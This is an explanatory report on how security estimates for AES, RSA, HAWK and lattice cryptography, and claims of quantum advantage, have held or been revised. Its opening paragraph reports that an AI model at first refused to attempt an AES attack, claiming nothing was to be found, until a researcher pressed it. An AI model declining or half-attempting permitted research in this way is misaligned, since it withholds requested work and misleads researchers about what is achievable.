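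The AES attack nearly went undiscovered. In the first runs, the model refused to work on the problem and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher in existence. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped after those first runs, it could have concluded that a strong model had failed to improve on the best known attack. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to check it.

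**1024-bit RSA.** For decades, people judged the difficulty of forging RSA signatures by the difficulty of factoring the key. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed in 2026 that forgery takes far less computation for an attacker with temporary access to a service that applies the private key to unpadded data, meaning data without the fixed extra bits that signing software normally adds. Common RSA signature schemes do not provide such access. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the researchers' computation took about 1,380 core-years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring a 1024-bit key. They wrote their code without AI. The table compares the old and new estimates, with the RSA figures from Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*.

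| Target | Bits of security before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 64 | 38 |
| HAWK-512 | 150 | 108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 | 182 |
| Unpadded RSA, 1024-bit key | 80 | 65 |
| Unpadded RSA, 2048-bit key | 112 | 90 |
| Unpadded RSA, 3072-bit key | 128 | 105 |
| Unpadded RSA, 4096-bit key | 144 | 119 |

In November, Google DeepMind announced two further results that its AI agents had reached with researchers from the same institutions. The first is that padding a signature no longer makes forgery harder if the attacker controls at least about half of the data in the signed block. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the new attack on 1024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the previous best, a loss of about 11 bits of security. A test on an earlier 1024-bit benchmark took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The second result is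 that factoring many keys of the same length together cuts the average work for each further 1024-bit key by a factor of 30, or about 5 bits. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

Unlike in the earlier failures, the estimates for factoring a single RSA key did not change. The mistake was to assume that an attacker would have to factor the key, or would attack only one key at a time.

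### A faster method that is slower at every real size

*Lattice* codes rely on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one such problem, *learning with errors*, the task is to find a list of secret numbers from many weighted sums of them, each with a small random error added. In the unstructured version, every sum uses fresh random weights. Structured versions reuse short blocks of weights in a regular pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured versions.

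On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning the exponent grows like a fixed power of log n instead of a power of n. Earlier attacks took exponential time, so the new method needs far less work for large enough n. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean.

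Such a collapse can leave real keys no easier to break. For example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^3).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,728 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |

The new attack outperforms the old one only at sizes above about 9,100, where neither is feasible. At smaller sizes an attacker would keep using the old attack, so the bits of security stay the same.

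The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated the computing resources Anthropic's actual algorithm would need. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2^1000 as a number of qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

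Both standards fix n, the length of one structured block, at 256. They increase security by adding blocks, but the algorithm's great advantage appears only when the blocks themselves get longer. The group expects others to improve the attack soon. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group thinks the key question is whether such improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

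A polynomial-time method for factoring might also be too slow to use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a hypothetical method that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit number. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 41 million years to break a 2,048-bit key this way. The attack on SIKE, however, took little computation at the sizes people meant to use.

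The other three papers, by contrast, show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If breaking a code would also provide a way to solve an older problem, decades of failed attempts on that problem are evidence that the code is hard to break. The review group said the findings strengthen the theoretical basis of codes that use unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on the mainstream unstructured codes, with or without a quantum computer, and no better classical attack on the structured ones.

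The four papers changed experts' confidence without changing the published number of bits of security. Kyber's designers had rated their scheme as if its lattice were unstructured, because the best known attacks did not use the structure (quoted in The cr.yp.to blog, 2026). PQShield (2026), a security company, likewise found in a March evaluation that structured attacks did no better than general ones at ML-KEM's settings. Both statements remain true at the sizes in use. But The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its algorithm "a limited signal" that others could find weaknesses in structured lattices, and the company's long-term confidence in such lattices fell. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

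### Estimates that held

Many estimates of how hard codes are to break have held up for decades. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) argues that attackers very rarely break an established modern code by direct mathematical attack. It says the last one to fail catastrophically was RC4, a cipher from 1987, while AES, from 1998, had "barely a scratch" and SHA-2, a 2001 standard for computing short fingerprints of data, was untouched in practice. The best published attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. The number field sieve has been the best general factoring method for ordinary computers since the early 1990s. Estimates for quantum computers have changed more. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* says the estimated number of physical qubits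 needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen from tens of millions to about 10,000.

Failed attacks are good evidence that a code is hard to break only if they would probably have found any weakness. Suppose a code has a 50% chance of hiding a serious flaw, and a review finds nothing. If the review had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that one exists drops to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the figure drops only to about 44%. HAWK's two years of review turned out to be closer to the second case, since a model later needed only 60 hours to find a weakness. The first AES runs would also have been weak evidence, because the model hardly attempted the problem.

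The review group therefore asked AI laboratories to publish their failures as well, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each (quoted in Zvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Green, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly hoped that people would have better reason to trust the new codes if they survived attack by strong AI models. Mistaken attacks can also be informative. In the summer of 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, circulated a draft of a fast quantum method that would have undermined lattice codes if it had worked. About two weeks later, according to Keyfactor, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's argument could not lead to an efficient solution, which ruled out his approach but not others.

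### Which cases become famous

RSA-129, LCS35 and SIKE are a poor sample for estimating how often experts are wrong. The first two were public challenges with memorable forecasts, and SIKE made news because it was broken so suddenly, while a cipher that stays unbroken for another year gets no coverage. Codes in everyday use are a sample biased the other way, because standards bodies drop broken candidates before anyone relies on them.

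Counting every candidate in a competition is fairer. Bernstein took all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 and called a scheme broken if a published attack on its smallest version needed less computation than a key search on AES-128. Researchers broke 20 of them, or 29%, during the first round, which lasted about a year. An earlier estimate from the 15 candidates in the AES competition was about a third within 12 months. These figures cover only known attacks, so the true share of weak schemes may be higher. They also describe new proposals, so they would greatly overstate the yearly risk for a cipher that has survived 25 years of attacks.

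Bernstein also warns that any selection that excludes schemes already known to be broken looks perfect at first, and that its failure rate becomes clear only as researchers develop new attacks. NIST's choice of SIKE for the fourth round, weeks before researchers broke it, is an extreme example. But so few schemes reached that round that this one failure is weak evidence of how reliable NIST's choices are.

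Younger and more structured problems have fared worse in these cases, plausibly because fewer people have attacked the young ones and because structure gives attackers more to work with, though it also gives designers small keys and fast calculations. The attack on SIKE depended on extra information in its keys that the underlying mathematical problem does not require. HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that nobody had exploited. *Risks of lattice KEMs* (2021), by the team behind the lattice scheme NTRU Prime, had already warned that lattice schemes were riskier than people commonly acknowledged. It blamed "cryptanalytic overload", meaning that experts had too many proposals to examine, and recommended NTRU Prime as the least risky lattice scheme.

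The cases do not show how much of the risk comes from a scheme's age and how much from its structure, because the new schemes were usually also the structured ones. RSA is both old and highly structured. At current key sizes it has survived direct attack by ordinary computers, but it lost at least 15 bits of security in 2026 when researchers found an attack that avoids factoring. Schemes can also lose security gradually. Bernstein wrote to an internet standards mailing list that one family of attacks on Kyber had improved by more than 10 bits, with no single dramatic break.

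The review group recommends *hybrids*, which combine two codes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each code had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 1%. But the failures may not be independent. IT-Administrator reports that the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices. A single discovery about algorithms can therefore weaken codes that the researchers who made it were not studying.

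## Tests of quantum computers

A 2,048-bit RSA key is safe from Shor's algorithm only while nobody has a quantum computer large and accurate enough to break it that way. Anyone who relies on such keys therefore needs an upper bound on what quantum hardware can do. Engineers designed most tests of this hardware to show progress, so the tests mainly give lower bounds. A few measurements also give upper bounds, but these hold only under conditions that better engineering can remove.

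### Parts, whole machines and problems

A quantum program, or *circuit*, is a sequence of *gates*, most of which act on one or two qubits. *Benchmarking quantum computers* (Proctor, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that gates typically fail between 0.01% and 1% of the time, compared with about 10^−23 % for an ordinary computer's instructions. Most tests therefore measure errors.

Component tests measure the error rates of individual gates. In the most common one, *randomized benchmarking*, the tester runs a random sequence of gates and then a final gate that should undo all of them. The qubits return to their starting state less often as the sequence gets longer, and the rate of this decline gives the average error per gate. Component tests can miss errors that appear only when many parts run together. On Google's Sycamore chip, two-qubit gates failed 0.36% of the time when run alone and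 0.62% when all the qubits were in use, as *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* reports.

Whole-machine tests run complete circuits, so they also test the software that translates and arranges the gates. IBM's *quantum volume* test uses random circuits with as many layers as qubits and measures the largest size at which the machine still mostly returns the likelier outputs. The tester has to use an ordinary computer to work out which outputs are likelier, so the test becomes impractical for circuits too large to simulate.

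Problem-solving tests check only the final answer. If the problem is easy for a classical computer, the classical computers inside a quantum computer can do nearly all the computation. Proctor and colleagues cite several well-known experiments that factored 15 using a shortened version of Shor's algorithm. The experimenters could shorten it only because they already knew the factors. If a circuit is easy to simulate, the machine's software can also calculate the result and give the qubits a trivial circuit that outputs it. Proctor and colleagues conclude that a good test on classically easy problems must restrict the classical computing that the machine may use.

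Two of these measurements give upper bounds on a machine's power. Gate error rates limit the length of a program that runs directly on the physical qubits. If each of 1,000 operations independently fails 0.5% of the time, only 0.7% of runs are free of errors, and a program with a billion operations would practically never finish without one. Error correction removes this limit. The number of qubits gives a bound that holds even for undiscovered quantum algorithms, because an ordinary computer can simulate n qubits by storing all 2^n amplitudes. Google's team did this for up to 43 qubits on a supercomputer in Jülich. Such a supercomputer can therefore compute anything a 43-qubit machine can, though the quantum machine may be faster. Each extra qubit doubles the memory required, so this bound is no use for a machine with 100 good qubits.

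### Random circuit sampling

To show that a quantum computer can outperform ordinary ones, researchers chose *random circuit sampling*, a task that has little practical use but suits noisy hardware and is hard to simulate. A program picks gates at random to form a circuit. The quantum computer then runs the circuit about a million times, measuring the qubits each time to get a string with one bit per qubit. The largest circuits on Sycamore had 53 qubits, 1,113 one-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates.

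Interference makes some strings more likely than others. There are about 9 × 10^15 possible strings, so hardly any appears twice in a million runs, and counting repeats cannot reveal the likelier ones. The scorer instead uses an ordinary computer to calculate P(x), the probability that a perfect machine would return each observed string x. For n qubits, the score is

F = 2^n × (average of P(x) over the observed strings) − 1.

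A machine that returns uniformly random strings scores 0, because the probabilities of its strings average 1/2^n. For large random circuits, a perfect machine returns strings whose probabilities average 2/2^n, so it scores 1. A machine that works perfectly 0.2% of the time and otherwise returns random strings scores 0.002, about the score Sycamore achieved. The random error in the score is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of samples. With a million samples, the error would be 0.001, too large to measure such a small score well, so the team collected 30 million and got 0.00224 ± 0.00021.

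Google's team estimated that calculating the ideal probabilities for its hardest circuits would have taken millions of years, so it got this score from versions that were easier to simulate, with some of the gates joining two halves of the chip removed. On circuits the team could check in full, the simplified and complete versions scored about the same, and both matched a prediction based on the error rates of individual parts. This is reasonable evidence that the chip worked, but it relies on extrapolation for the hardest circuits. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds that some methods get high scores without sampling from the correct distribution.

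### From 10,000 years to 86 seconds

In October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to draw a million samples, a task it said would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years (Martinis and Boixo, 2019, *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*). The 10,000-year estimate was for one simulation method, which split the circuit in half because the full list of amplitudes did not fit in the supercomputer's main memory. Google's researchers predicted in their paper that others would find simulations that needed less computation, but they expected quantum hardware to improve faster.

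IBM researchers replied the same month. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, 2019) proposed keeping the amplitudes on hard disks. At eight bytes each, 2^53 amplitudes take up 72 petabytes, and the Summit supercomputer had 250 petabytes of disk space (Aaronson, *Quantum supremacy*). IBM's *On quantum supremacy* estimates that the simulation would take 2.5 days. This is about 1.5 million times shorter than 10,000 years, and the whole difference comes from the method. But the method would soon have run out of disk space, since 55 qubits would need 288 petabytes.

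Later methods avoided storing all the amplitudes by using *tensor networks*. A program represents each gate as a small table of numbers and combines the tables one after another until only the result is left. Combining them in a bad order creates enormous intermediate tables. Qiu and colleagues report that such methods reduced the time for Sycamore's task to days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then hours, then minutes. In 2024 a team with 1,432 GPUs drew three million samples in about 86 seconds, while Sycamore had needed 600 seconds for the same number.

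The comparison between quantum and classical computers had changed quickly by 2021. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes a 56-qubit task on the Chinese chip Zuchongzhi that was 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's. Google's 2019 estimate for Sycamore implied that a supercomputer would need at least a million years to simulate the new task. The 2021 paper estimated about eight years.

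Theory also limits how far noisy quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones at random circuit sampling. In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved that if every gate has a fixed error rate, an ordinary computer can imitate the noisy output of typical random circuits in polynomial time. Their method writes the output as a sum over many possible histories of the circuit. Noise reduces a history's weight at every place where the history does something nontrivial. With 0.5% noise per place, a history with 1,000 such places keeps only 0.7% of its weight, so the program can ignore long histories and add up the short ones. The exponent in the running time grows as the error rate falls, so the method is far too slow for good hardware. The result still implies that without error correction or ever-better gates, a quantum computer cannot keep an exponential lead at this task as it grows.

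### Willow, Quantum Echoes and IBM's circuits

In December 2024 Google reported that its 105-qubit chip Willow had taken under five minutes to finish a sampling task that would take a leading supercomputer about 10^25 years. Nobody has announced a simulation of the task. But as with Sycamore, the 10^25-year estimate assumes particular simulation methods, and nobody can directly score the samples.

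Google's *Quantum Echoes* experiment of 2025 measured a number that another quantum computer could check. The machine runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures a different qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would restore the starting state, so the result shows how far the disturbance has spread. The hardest version runs this cycle twice. On 65 qubits, Google's Willow chip took about 2.1 hours per circuit, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take 3.2 years, or 13,000 times as long. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) claims only that the experiment exceeds the capacity of "known classical algorithms".

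Researchers have since tried other simulation methods. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that had defeated earlier claims of quantum advantage. With moderate computing resources, the method failed on circuits with as few as 23 qubits. The team worked at Google and was testing its own company's claim. In November, *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) presented a polynomial-time method for qubits arranged in a line. The method relies on a physical assumption that the paper supports with theory and numerical tests. Google's result still stands because Willow's qubits form a grid, where the number of cases the method must add up grows faster than any polynomial.

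IBM and the University of Chicago tried another solution to the scoring problem. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of *Clifford gates*, a restricted set, so experimenters can measure how well a machine runs them. The team added extra qubits to detect errors and kept only the runs in which these qubits detected none. It then inserted *T gates*, which lie outside the Clifford set and make simulation hard, only where they don't disturb the error checks. This let the team carry over a guaranteed minimum *fidelity* from the Clifford circuit to the circuit with T gates. Fidelity measures, from 0 to 1, how close the machine's state is to the ideal one.

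On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that a 70-qubit circuit with 468 T gates had taken about 15 minutes, and that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) showed how to simulate the circuit. The qubits formed an open line, so a program could work along the line instead of forwards in time. The largest table it needed then had 2^35 entries, 1/256 as many as with the best order of calculation that IBM's general-purpose search had found. On 256 GPUs, the team calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes. It estimated that producing samples of the same quality would take under 11 minutes.

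IBM's team then joined the ends of the line to form a ring of 64 qubits with 314 T gates. Manabe and colleagues judged this circuit beyond their method. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) found it infeasible for every leading algorithm they examined, though they expected better ones to appear. In November Qiu and colleagues sampled it on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds on the quantum computer. The simulation also had a higher guaranteed fidelity, at least 0.908 compared with the quantum computer's 0.349.

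Qiu and colleagues trace this result to the error checks. Good checks leave few places for T gates early in the circuit, and late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers. IBM's team responded with a circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half. The methods Qiu and colleagues used cannot feasibly simulate this version, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162.

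They also simulated an older 70-qubit IBM experiment for which the experimenters had estimated classical times of up to 10^25 seconds. Strong entanglement between the qubits, meaning that their measurement results were linked, made conventional simulation look infeasible. It also makes half of the output bits behave like fair coin tosses, so the program picks those 35 bits at random and then calculates the other 35 from a state small enough to fit on two GPUs.

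| Experiment | Quantum time | Early classical estimate | Best classical result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 3 million samples | 10 minutes | tens of thousands of years | 86 seconds |
| IBM, 70 qubits, no T gates | 33 minutes | up to 10^25 seconds | 21 minutes |
| IBM, 70 qubits, 468 T gates | 16 minutes | infeasible | 11 minutes (projected) |
| IBM, 64 qubits, 314 T gates | 14.5 minutes | infeasible | 14.4 minutes |
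| Quantum Echoes, 65 qubits | 2.1 hours | 3.2 years | no feasible simulation |

The quantum computers in the first four rows performed as their makers reported, and their measured speeds have not changed. The claimed advantages shrank because each team had compared its machine with the best simulation method known at the time, and faster methods were found later. A new method can only reduce such an advantage, so the Quantum Echoes figure of 13,000 is best read as an upper limit on the advantage over a machine like Frontier, with no proved lower limit.

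### Why factoring records are a poor gauge

Quantum factoring records hardly reflect progress, even though factoring seems a better test because anyone can check the answer by multiplying. The record for ordinary computers is informative, since it has risen gradually as methods and machines improved.

In 2025, Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, explained why quantum computers had still not properly factored 21, though they had factored 15 in 2001. Shor's algorithm multiplies by a chosen number, then by its square, then by the square of that, and so on, keeping only the remainder after division by the number to be factored. If the chosen number is 2, the multipliers for 15 reduce to 2, 4, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, and multiplying a four-bit number by 2 or 4 modulo 15 only rotates its bits. For 21, the multipliers reduce to 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and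 so on. They never reach 1, and there is no similar shortcut for multiplying by them. By Gidney's count, the circuit for factoring 15 has 21 two-qubit gates, and the circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405.

Experimenters have reported factoring much larger numbers, but with special help. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published records using a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog that barked three times. Some of the record numbers were products of two primes so close to the number's square root that an ordinary computer finds them immediately. Gutmann and Neuhaus recommended using random primes that the experimenters don't know and banning any simplification beforehand. Proctor and colleagues ask for the same restriction on classical help.

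Even an honest record for the largest number factored would stay low for years and then rise suddenly, because factoring large numbers requires error correction. Proctor and colleagues expect useful runs of Shor's algorithm to need billions of gates. The table shows the chance that a run has no errors if each operation fails independently at the given rate.

| Error rate per operation | 21 operations | 2,405 operations | 1 billion operations |
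|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 9% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 79% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100% | 100% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% |

From the second row to the third, the machine becomes 10,000 times more accurate but still can't finish the long run. Two further tenfold improvements raise its chance of success from almost zero to 90%.

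Error correction can deliver such improvements quickly. It spreads the information in one *logical* qubit over many *physical* qubits, so the machine can detect and repair errors. If the physical qubits are good enough, each step up in code size divides the remaining error rate by a roughly constant factor. Factoring an n-bit number on a quantum computer takes about n^3 operations, so a 2,048-bit key takes about 235 times as many operations as a 100-digit number, and needs about six times as many logical qubits. If each step up in code size divides errors by 12, three steps would more than make up for the longer run. A quantum computer that could factor 100-digit numbers would therefore be close to breaking RSA-2048, whereas for ordinary computers the second task is vastly harder than the first.

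This forecast assumes that errors will keep falling by the same factor in machines with many thousands of qubits, and nobody has tested that assumption. But the logical error rate and the factor by which it falls are much better signs of progress than the largest number factored.

### How many qubits RSA-2048 needs

Another way to set a ceiling is to compare the size of existing machines with the size needed for the attack. In 2019, the best estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Gidney reduced this in 2025 to under a million qubits running for less than a week, and a February 2026 preprint by the company Iceberg Quantum reduced the number of qubits to below 100,000 (路老闆, 2026, *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎*).

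Better algorithms and better error correction contributed about equally to the 20-fold drop in physical qubits between 2019 and 2025. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the number of logical qubits at about 6,190 in the earlier design and 1,400 in the later one, a factor of 4.4. This reduction came from an algorithm by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that uses far fewer logical qubits but many more gates. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell from about 3,200 to about 700, a factor of 4.5, mainly because of better error correction. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) names two of the advances in error correction, a denser way to store logical qubits and a way to prepare the special states that some gates consume with fewer resources.

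Part of the saving in qubits came from accepting a longer run. The total amount of quantum computing may not have fallen much, since the 2019 design used 160 million qubit-hours and the 2025 design uses up to 168 million. But an attacker who can wait a week needs only the smaller machine, which is much easier to build.

The drop below 100,000 qubits came mainly from the denser error-correcting codes in a design called Pinnacle. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, lacks efficient software for identifying errors, and would take nearly a month to run. A larger machine with simpler connections might be easier to build.

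Other designs assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that versions with many parallel operations would need about 67,000 to 102,000 atoms for RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates a run time of 3.14 days with about 23,000 cat qubits, a kind of superconducting qubit, assuming that they practically never flip between 0 and 1. If they flip about once an hour, the number of qubits needed rises to about 45,000.

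Real hardware may also need more qubits than these figures suggest. At the error rates measured in superconducting machines, the median qubit requirement is about 4.6 times the usual estimate, according to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026). The 90% range spans a factor of about 40 because the required code size rises steeply as the error rate approaches the level at which error correction stops working.

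All of these figures describe machines that would be large enough if they worked as assumed, and none is a proved minimum. The published requirement fell by a factor of more than 200 in seven years, and better qubits account for only part of that drop. A claim that an existing computer is a thousand times too small to break RSA-2048 therefore depends on the best published design, just as a code's bits of security depend on the best published attack.

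### How an ordinary computer can check a quantum one

Multiplying the factors of a large number confirms that they are correct, but not that a quantum computer found them. A *proof of quantumness* is a test that a quantum computer can pass but that, under some hardness assumption, an ordinary computer cannot.

One approach hides a secret in a circuit, so that the right outputs follow a pattern only the checker knows. Qiu and colleagues recount that the first scheme of this kind failed when someone found a way to extract the secret with an ordinary computer. Other researchers build circuits that return one string, known to the checker, unusually often.

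In 2018, Zvika Brakerski and colleagues published a stronger approach that uses questions and answers. The checker picks a function that sends exactly two inputs to each output, and keeps a secret that reveals both inputs for any output. Anyone without the secret would have to solve learning with errors, the lattice problem behind several post-quantum cryptographic schemes, to find two inputs with the same output.

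The quantum computer puts all inputs into superposition, applies the function, measures the output and reports it. The superposition now contains only the two inputs that give that output, for example 1011 and 0110. The checker then tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for one of the inputs, which the machine gets by measuring. On tails, it asks for a string that the machine gets by making the two inputs interfere. The inputs in the example differ in the first, second and fourth bits, so a correct string has an even number of 1s in those positions. 1100 passes and 0100 fails. The quantum computer can answer either question, but not both, because the measurement that answers one destroys the superposition needed for the other.

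An ordinary program can choose an input first and report the function's output for it. It always passes on heads but can only guess on tails, so it passes 75% of the time. If a program could do much better, someone could save its state after it reports the output, ask one question, restore the state and ask the other. Having both answers would contradict the assumption that learning with errors is hard. Under that assumption, an ordinary program would score at least 90 out of 100 rounds in fewer than one in a thousand tests, while a perfect quantum computer would score 100. Experimenters have run small versions of the test, but with functions that an ordinary computer could break.

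Passing one of these tests sets a lower bound on a system's power, because it shows that the system either has a working quantum computer or can solve a problem that most cryptographers consider infeasible for ordinary computers. Neither passing nor failing sets an upper bound, because the owner of a quantum computer can fail the test by leaving it switched off, and a machine that passes with 1,000 qubits may have a million.

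IBM's fidelity guarantee is weaker in this respect. Martiel and colleagues call it device-dependent, because the checker must trust the experimenters' account of the hardware and assume that its noise has a certain general form. The guarantee is useful to a laboratory that wants to know how well its own machine works, but a checker could not use it to detect deception by a machine's owner.

### Hardware at the end of 2026

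Nobody has announced breaking RSA-2048 with a quantum computer, and known machines remain far too small to do it. IBM's largest chip, Condor, has 1,121 superconducting qubits, and in 2025 Harvard physicists demonstrated error correction in a system of 448 atoms (Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025)). Error rates have recently improved much faster than qubit counts. In October 2026 Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking on Helios, which uses 98 charged atoms as qubits. Google's Willow had about 772 per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

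Quantinuum enlarged a logical qubit from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37, and the error rate fell about twelvefold each time. If this continued for six more steps, the error rate would fall to about two in a trillion, with 271 physical qubits per logical qubit. A hundred such logical qubits would need about 27,000 physical qubits, close to the 30,000 that the company projects for an error rate of one in a trillion.

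The record covers only stored information. For a simple operation between two logical qubits, The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses, more than ten times the record's error rate. Helios can hold only two logical qubits of the largest size, while the 2025 attack on RSA-2048 needs about 1,400. Quantinuum (2026) expects to have its first fully error-corrected general-purpose computer, Apollo, by 2029.

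## How much quantum hardware could add to an AI system

Suppose testers have measured an AI system that runs on ordinary chips, and its owner then connects it to a large, error-corrected quantum computer. Nobody has such a machine yet, but a capability ceiling meant to hold for ten years has to allow for one. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than classical ones. A quantum computer therefore helps only with tasks it can do in far fewer steps than a classical computer.

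### Which tasks get faster

| Best known quantum speed-up | Examples | What quantum hardware would add |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Factoring, simulating quantum matter | Some infeasible tasks become feasible |
| Quadratic | Searching candidates that follow no useful pattern | The number of steps falls to about its square root |
| None | Running a neural network, most everyday computing | Nothing |

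The quantum state of a chain of n tiny magnets has 2^n amplitudes, as does the state of n qubits, so a quantum computer needs only about one qubit per magnet to represent it. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that an error-corrected quantum computer can simulate such systems faster than a classical computer once they have more than a few tens of magnets. An AI system that designs catalysts or new materials could benefit directly from this speedup.

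These exponential gains are unproved, because nobody has ruled out a fast classical method. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, note that virtually every claimed computational gain depends on the unproved conjecture that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that classical computers cannot. They consider the advantage of Shor's factoring algorithm well founded, because decades of work have produced no fast classical alternative. They are less sure of an advantage in simulating materials, where classical methods keep improving.

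For tasks in the last row, a quantum computer would be far slower than an ordinary one. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares one ordinary chip with a future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits, using optimistic assumptions about the quantum computer. The chip performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiplications per second, and the quantum computer would perform about 10,500. If a language model needs a trillion multiplications to produce a word, the chip would take about 5 milliseconds and the quantum computer about three years.

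The table covers only known algorithms, so tasks can move between rows. Some structured lattice problems moved up in November 2026, when Anthropic published its quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. "None" means only that nobody has published a useful speed-up.

### What no computer can do

An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve any problem that a quantum computer can. It could simulate the quantum computer by storing all its amplitudes, although 300 qubits would have about 10^90 of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers therefore cannot solve problems that no ordinary program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program eventually stops.

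Grabowska and Gunia (2024) use this fact in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* to argue against several AI writers' prediction that quantum computers will help to create a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. One supposed route is *hypercomputation*, or solving problems that no ordinary computer can solve at all. Proposals for it usually need infinite memory or infinitely precise measurements, but physics limits how much information fits in a finite space. The 2^n amplitudes of n qubits do not get around this limit, because measuring n qubits yields at most n bits of information, as Alexander Holevo proved in 1973.

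Quantum hardware could also speed up existing AI methods. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have found quadratic quantum speed-ups for the step in which the program chooses an action. But the program also learns from the environment's responses, and a faster computer does not make a robot's arm move or a customer reply sooner. Grabowska and Gunia also consider the idea that a quantum computer might reproduce human thought because thought depends on quantum effects in the brain. They find no good evidence for this idea.

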